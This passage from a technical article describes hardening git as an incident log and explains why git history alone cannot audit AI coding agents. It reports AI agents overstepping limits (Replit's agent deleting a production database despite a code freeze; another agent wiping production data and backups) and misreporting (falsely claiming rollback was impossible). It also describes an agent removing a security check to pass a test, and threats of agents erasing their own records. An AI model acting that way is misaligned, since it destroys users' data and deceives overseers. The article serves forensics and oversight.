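**6. Independent copy.** Somebody other than the log's administrator should control a second copy of the repository. This copy should accept only commits that build on what it already has, raise an alert otherwise, and never delete abandoned commits. An exact mirror is unsuitable because it also applies forced updates and deletions, so a false history would replace the true one.

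**7. Send the latest commit's hash to an outside party.** This is git's version of a checkpoint. At the next audit, the auditor uses the first command from step 2 to check whether the `main` branch still builds on the commit whose hash they received. The hash also limits backdating. If the auditor received the hash of commit 3 at 17:10 on 3 March, that commit must have existed by then, whatever dates it contains. If the repository uses SHA-1, the company should also send the latest SHA-256 hash from the event files.

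Steps 1 to 4 take about an afternoon and prevent accidents. Steps 6 and 7 matter more against someone who controls the server, because that person can reverse every setting in step 3.

### Recording who moved the branch

Branch protection is a setting in the hosting service's database, so cloning the repository doesn't copy it. An administrator can switch it off, change the history and switch it on again, leaving a trace only in the service's audit log.

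That log may not last long. GitHub's documentation has given a limit of 180 days for most events in an organisation's audit log, but only seven days for git events, such as uploads to a repository. Limits change and depend on the customer's contract, so a company needs to check its own. Several of the incidents described earlier came to light after more than 70 days, when a seven-day log would no longer have covered them. A company can keep the events for longer by exporting the audit log every day to storage that the repository's administrator can't change. Yelgundhalli and colleagues also point out that customers can't verify the log. Someone who broke into the service could delete or alter events before anyone exports them.

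Yelgundhalli and colleagues developed an open-source tool, gittuf, that puts a signed record of branch changes inside the repository. LWN compares this record to the reflog, except that it is part of the repository and has a signature on every entry. In the invented case it would work like this:

1. The reviewer uploads commit 6, which reports the missed payments. The reviewer's copy of gittuf adds an entry saying that `main` now points to commit 6. The entry contains the hash of the previous entry and the reviewer's signature.
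2. Another engineer downloads the changes. That engineer's copy of gittuf checks that the record has only grown, and that the signer had permission to move `main`.
3. If the server later presents `main` at commit 5, the branch doesn't match the last entry, and the check fails.

The repository also stores the permissions, which can require, for example, two of three named people to approve each change. gittuf applies the permissions that were in force when the change happened, so removing a former employee's key doesn't invalidate their earlier work. Nobody can delete a mistaken entry, but a later entry can mark it as revoked, much as a later event supersedes an earlier one in the incident log.

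Using gittuf adds little storage or delay. On the Git and Kubernetes repositories, it increased storage by less than 4%. Checking a change took less than a tenth of a second on average with rules about branches, and up to 0.59 seconds with rules about individual folders. The evidence that gittuf stops attacks is weaker. Yelgundhalli and colleagues concluded that it could have protected against seven past attacks, but they relied on published accounts and did not re-enact the attacks.

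gittuf also has limits that matter for an incident log:

- It protects only changes made after the company installs it, and readers need a trustworthy way to get the first set of keys.
- If someone clicks "merge" on a hosting service's website, the service makes the change, and it normally has no key that gittuf accepts.
- A server can keep presenting an old but genuine version of everything. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this out of scope because developers talk to one another and would soon notice. Readers of a log that gets a few events a week might not.
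- An ordinary download of the repository doesn't include gittuf's record, so the independent copy has to request it.
- A company that holds all the signing keys can rewrite both the log and gittuf's record.

gittuf is still maturing and, according to its design document, is at the "incubating" stage of the Open Source Security Foundation. If a single logging program makes all the changes to `main`, the seven steps are probably enough. gittuf is more useful when several people can change the branch directly and might later disagree about who made a change.

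### Erasing personal data from git

Git's protections make lawful erasure as conspicuous as tampering. Suppose the company finds in June that an event from 3 March contains a customer's name. At 21 events a week, about 270 commits have followed it after 13 weeks. To remove the name, the company has to:

1. create new versions of that commit and everything after it
2. lift the ban on forced updates and move `main` to the new history
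3. delete the old commits from the server and the independent copy, including their reflogs
4. get everyone else with a copy to delete it

Erasing a name from the git history creates new commits, which need new signatures, and any hashes the auditor received after the name was added will no longer match. The company should tell the auditor before erasing the name. While both histories still exist, an independent person should confirm that they differ only in the erased text. The company can then add a `redacted` event to the log and send the auditor a new hash.

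Deleting just the one file from git's storage doesn't solve the problem, because the trees would still contain its plain, unsalted hash. According to Git's documentation, git may also treat a repository as corrupt if an expected object is missing.

The fourth task on the list may be impossible. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) reports a recommendation to disable forking (duplicating a repository) because a fork can make a private repository's secrets public. A fork can also expose names and addresses this way.

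Keeping personal data out of the log from the start is much easier than removing it from git history later. If free text and evidence are stored outside the log, as described earlier, erasing something adds one event to the repository and leaves the existing commits unchanged.

Commit messages and author details are easy to overlook. The message should contain only the incident's identifier and the event number. Git also copies the author's name and email address into every commit, but it accepts any text in those fields, so staff can use identifiers such as `staff-0233`. The hosting service may then label their signatures "Unverified", because it requires the email address to match the key's owner, so the company has to check signatures against its own list of keys.

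### When another store is better

Git works well for an incident log that records a few events a day, is written mostly by engineers, and that every reader is allowed to see in full. It is a poor choice in four other situations.

Git has no read permissions for individual files, so anyone who can download the repository can read all of it. A company that wants only two people to see entries about a harassment complaint needs to keep those entries in a separate repository or in a database with its own permissions.

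The second is personal data in free text that has to stay with the rest of the entry, for instance because the company's case-management software requires it. An insert-only database with a separate encryption key for each person makes erasing that data less disruptive than it would be in git.

The third is volume, because the company's agents produce about 25,000 activity records a day, and a commit for each would soon make the repository slow and unwieldy. Bernstein's *Tracker audit log* describes an alternative from a tool that coordinates coding agents. The tool appends a record of each change an agent makes to a ticket to a single file, and it configures git to ignore that file. The records form a hash chain, and each also has a code that the tool computes with a secret key. Bernstein leaves write-once storage to the operator and suggests services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Checking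 the codes requires the same key as creating them, so an auditor who can verify a record could also forge one.

The fourth is a legal or contractual duty to use storage that nobody can alter. Git can help expose a change, but it can't stop the server's owner from making one. The company could still write events in git and copy each one to write-once storage.

Staff who don't use git, such as customer support, can also fill in a web form, and the logging program can turn each form into a commit.

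### Four threats, before and after

The hardened column below assumes all seven steps.

| Threat | Default settings | Hardened settings |
|---|---|---|
| A careless editor changes an old event | The current version shows the new text. The original stays in the history, where few people look | The automatic check rejects the change |
| An agent tries to remove the record of its own action | If its credential opens the repository, it can edit files or replace the history under any author's name | Its credential doesn't open the repository. It would have to take over another account first |
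| An administrator rewrites the history | Later readers get the false version, and clean-up eventually deletes the original | The administrator can still do it, but the independent copy and the outside hash expose it. Events since the last outside hash and the last copy are unprotected |
| The hosting company, or somebody who has broken into it, presents a false history | Readers without an earlier copy have nothing to compare it with | It can't sign new events with the company's keys, and the outside hash exposes missing or altered ones. It can still block access or delay new events |

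## Git history as a record of what an agent did

Many teams assume that a coding agent needs no separate audit trail, because everything it does is in git anyway. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Every action that matters changes a file that git tracks.
2. The agent or a person commits every such change.
3. Each commit identifies who or what made it.
4. The history survives until somebody needs it.

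If any of these conditions is false for an action, git can't replace the activity record for that action. The history in an ordinary code repository often doesn't survive, because engineers routinely rewrite their own branches. A company could fix that with the settings and outside copies already described for the incident log. But those measures protect only committed changes, and much of what an agent does is never committed.

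### The Replit incident

An agent can send an email, charge a card or read a password without changing anything in the repository, so git history can miss these actions. It also leaves out files the team has told git to ignore and everything outside the repository's folder.

A July 2025 incident on Replit, an online platform for building software, shows how much this can matter. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an app with a live database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force, meant to prevent any change to production systems. A project file called `replit.md` also contained the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to the agent's messages in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*.

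On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent first told him only that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it. When he asked directly, it replied that it had deleted everything without permission. It said it had seen queries come back empty and had run `npm run db:push`, which looked safe because a database tool had reported no changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

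The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of a Register report, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with restoring it.

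The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and promised a planning-only mode for the agent. The freeze had been an instruction that nothing enforced, and on 20 July Lemkin reported that the agent had broken it again.

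The deletion would have left no commit. Prisma, which makes a similar tool, explains that "push" commands of this kind change a live database to match the table structure recorded in the code. They write to the database, not the repository, so no tracked file changes. If somebody had committed `replit.md`, git could show which instruction was in force, but not that the agent had broken it.

Git couldn't have restored the records either. Soto's *Replit App History* (2025) explains that Replit restored code from git commits, while the database company Neon kept the history of the data, typically for up to seven days. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* warns that a rollback still leaves the database unchanged unless the user asks to include it, and that restoring a production database is a separate procedure.

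The public account of the command and the order of events comes largely from the agent's own messages, which were wrong about the rollback. In an incident log, those messages would belong under `agent_claims`.

A deletion in April 2026 was even closer to the invented case. An agent working on a staging task for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. According to AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), that single request also deleted the production database and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that access tokens with broad permissions had let the agent reach beyond staging. At first PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, so its founder helped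 customers reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, none of which were in a code repository.

### Seven events and one commit

In the invented case, the team's code repository contains only one of the seven events from 3 March that an investigator would want to know about.

| Event | In the git history? |
|---|---|
| The agent receives the staging task | No. Somebody sent the task to the harness |
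| The agent reads the credential | No. Reading changes no file |
| The agent opens the production database | No. Connecting changes no file |
| The agent deletes 1,240 customer records | No. The records were never in git |
| The agent reports success | No. The report was a message |
| The agent commits its clean-up script | Yes, at 14:12 |
| A backup restores 1,228 records | No. The backup system wrote to the database |

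The one commit contains a script for removing test records. Such scripts usually take the database's address from a setting outside the repository. A reviewer couldn't tell from the commit whether the script ever ran, or against which database.

If the agent had used the right database and deleted only test records, it would have committed the same script with the same message, so the git history would look the same whether or not the run did damage. If the agent had typed the deletion command directly without saving a script, git would contain no record of the deletion.

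### What squashing removes

Git also misses many changes to code because it stores only committed states, not the steps between them. An agent may edit a file ten times before committing it. It may also write a temporary script, run it and delete it before committing, so that no commit contains the script.

Squashing removes steps that the agent did commit. It combines all the commits on a branch into one, which contains only the difference between the start and the end. Many teams squash every branch as they merge it, because this keeps `main` short and readable. Suppose the clean-up agent had worked on its own branch and made four commits:

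| Commit | Change |
|---|---|
| A | Adds the clean-up script |
| B | Replaces the staging database's address in a settings file with production's |
| C | Puts the staging address back |
| D | Adds a test for the script |

The squashed commit contains the script and the test. The settings file is the same at the end as at the beginning, so it doesn't appear. Commit B, which an investigator would most want to see, is no longer in the history of `main`.

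GitHub usually shows the original commits on the page of the pull request (the proposal to merge the branch). However, an ordinary download of the repository doesn't include them, and a company that changes hosting services could lose them. It's safer to merge agents' branches without squashing and to have the harness commit after every edit. That would preserve commit B, but the history would still only record changes to files, not the commands the agent ran.

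### Whose commit is it?

Even without forgery, the author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it, because a coding agent usually commits through its shell under the developer's name.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) shows how much of an agent's work git history can attribute to humans. The project used language models to write a mathematical proof in a form that software can check, and model sessions produced all 2,778 commits. Of these, 464 were under accounts named after agents, and another 324 were under human accounts but had a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 1,990, or 72%, looked like human work because early sessions had run in developers' own terminals with their git credentials, and the team set up separate accounts and co-author lines only later. The team could correct the count because it knew that models had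 written everything, but a company whose engineers and agents share a repository couldn't correct its count this way.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that some agents end the commit message with a co-author line (one beginning "Co-authored-by:"), a few appear as the main author, others add text such as "Generated by", and some don't identify themselves. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, therefore had to search in several places. It found "Generated by Replit" in 385,668 commit messages. For the agent aider, it found 25,215 commits by 355 developers whose author names ended in "(aider)".

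Research on agents' code depends on such marks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot" and classed all other commits as non-agent. This rule works for finding examples, but it would have misclassified at least 1,990 commits in the mathematical project. Co-author lines are also easy to fake or delete, because git doesn't check them.

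Software can try to recognise an agent by its habits instead. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using features such as the length of descriptions and the style of commit messages. The classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. But distinguishing five known agents is a narrower problem than distinguishing agents from people, and *AgenTag* (2026) describes the latter as not yet established for pull requests. *AgenTag* also questions whether such classifiers rely on an agent's habits or on obvious marks such as templates. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses commits that carry no agent signature.

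Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use to an investigator, who needs to know which run made a commit. If a company's agents complete 500 tasks a day with the same coding tool, the name of the tool doesn't narrow the search. The company already has this information when the agent commits, so the harness can add it to the message:

```
Add clean-up script for test records

Agent-Run: 88213
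Agent-Version: db-cleanup-agent/2.3.1
Prompt-Version: cleanup-prompt-7
Requested-By: staff-0417
```

Readers can use the run number to find the activity record. Each agent should also have its own git account and signing key, and the server can reject any commit from those accounts that lacks a run number. Anyone who squashes a branch has to copy the run-number lines into the new commit message.

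Shared accounts cause the same confusion outside git. If three agents and an engineer all used `svc-cleanup`, the production database's log would show which account deleted the records but not which of the four was using it.

### What git records well

Git is an excellent record of what people prepared for an agent in advance. If a team keeps its prompts, policies, tool definitions and code in a repository, anyone can retrieve the exact text of any committed version and see which words changed between two of them. For instance, this command prints the clean-up agent's standing instructions as they were at one (invented) commit:

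```sh
git show 4e1c9a7:prompts/cleanup.md
```

Zhao distinguishes an agent's configuration, which shows what it could do, from the record of a run, which shows what it did. In Zhao's email example, the list of tools shows that the agent can write to any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The list doesn't show whether the agent emailed anyone else in March.

To connect the activity record to git history, the record has to include the hash of the commit from which the agent loaded its configuration. Otherwise, an investigator can see what was on `main` at 14:02 but not whether the company had deployed it. The harness should also not start if a configuration file has uncommitted changes, because the agent would then run on text that isn't in git. Some changes will still be missing from the customer's repository, such as a provider's update to a rented model.

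Hosting services also record who reviewed and approved each change. This is good evidence that a person accepted a new prompt or a wider permission, but the approval covers the text of the change, not everything an agent later does with it. If an engineer approved the clean-up script after 14:12, the approval applied to the script and not to the deletion, which had already happened ten minutes earlier. Approvals, like branch protection settings, are not included in a copy of the repository.

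For some incidents, git history contains the harmful change itself. If an agent removes a security check to make a test pass, the history includes both the change and the earlier version, which can be restored. *Git Is an Agent Database* (Bob, 2026) argues that people underuse git for agents and describes a prototype that restores an agent's workspace from snapshots in a hidden git repository. However, the prototype also has a separate append-only audit log.

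### Tools that link sessions to commits

Several tools are designed to link each commit to the agent session that produced it. Agent Trace, an open specification published by the coding-tool company Cursor in January 2026, defines a common format for these links. Each record lists a file, a range of lines and, optionally, the model and the web address of the conversation that produced them. To trace a line, a reader finds the commit that last changed it, then the record for that commit and the range containing the line.

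Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among its supporters. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, rated Agent Trace "Assess" in April (*Agent Trace*, 2026), which means it considers it worth exploring but does not yet recommend adopting it.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* specification (2026) is still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0. Its schema allows only two-part version numbers, so strict validation would reject the specification's own examples, which use "0.1.0". It also leaves open how to handle merges and rebases (a rebase recreates commits on top of a different one), which can break the link between a line of code and its record. *agentdiff*, a tool based on the specification, signs its records and gives each one its own identifier, so that the record doesn't depend on a commit hash that squashing would replace.

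The specification also doesn't settle where to keep the records. *agent-trace CLI* writes them to a folder on the developer's computer and shares them through git notes. A note is text that git attaches to an existing commit without changing the commit's hash, so notes are easy to add later, but the hash doesn't protect them. By default, git doesn't upload or download notes with a branch, and if somebody rewrites a commit, its note stays with the old version.

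Agent Trace's larger problem for incidents is that it describes lines in files and has no standard field for a deleted customer record or a sent email. In the invented case, it could link each line of the clean-up script to a conversation that might well contain the deletion command. The link would save an investigator time only if somebody had kept the transcript.

Session-checkpoint tools save the transcript too. Replit's checkpoints store the conversation and the agent's memory with the project's files, and each checkpoint creates a git commit. Checkpoints occur at milestones such as a finished feature, so a conversation may run for some time between them. Other tools put full transcripts on a separate branch to keep them out of the code's history.

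A transcript of the invented case could contain both the deletion command and the 14:09 success message. But git would then only store the harness's activity record, and an investigator would still have to compare that record with the production database's log.

### Which record answers which question

Git is the main source for only three of the thirteen questions below, although it helps with several others.

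| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did somebody ask the agent to do? | The harness's activity record |
| Which prompt, policy, tool definitions and code were in force? | Git, at the commit named in the activity record |
| Who approved a change to them? | The hosting service's review record |
| Who approved this particular action? | The log of the system that grants permission |
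| Which credential did the agent use? | The credential store's log, compared with the affected system's log |
| What did the agent read? | The activity record, compared with the access logs of the systems it read from |
| What did it try without success? | The log of the gateway between the agent and its tools |
| What did it change outside the repository? | The affected system's own log |
| Which code did it change? | Git, unless somebody squashed the branch |
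| Which run made a commit? | The run number in the git commit message, checked against the activity record |
| What did the agent report? | The activity record |
| What did the company recover? | The backup system's log and a new count of the records |
| Who in the company knew about it, and when? | The incident log |
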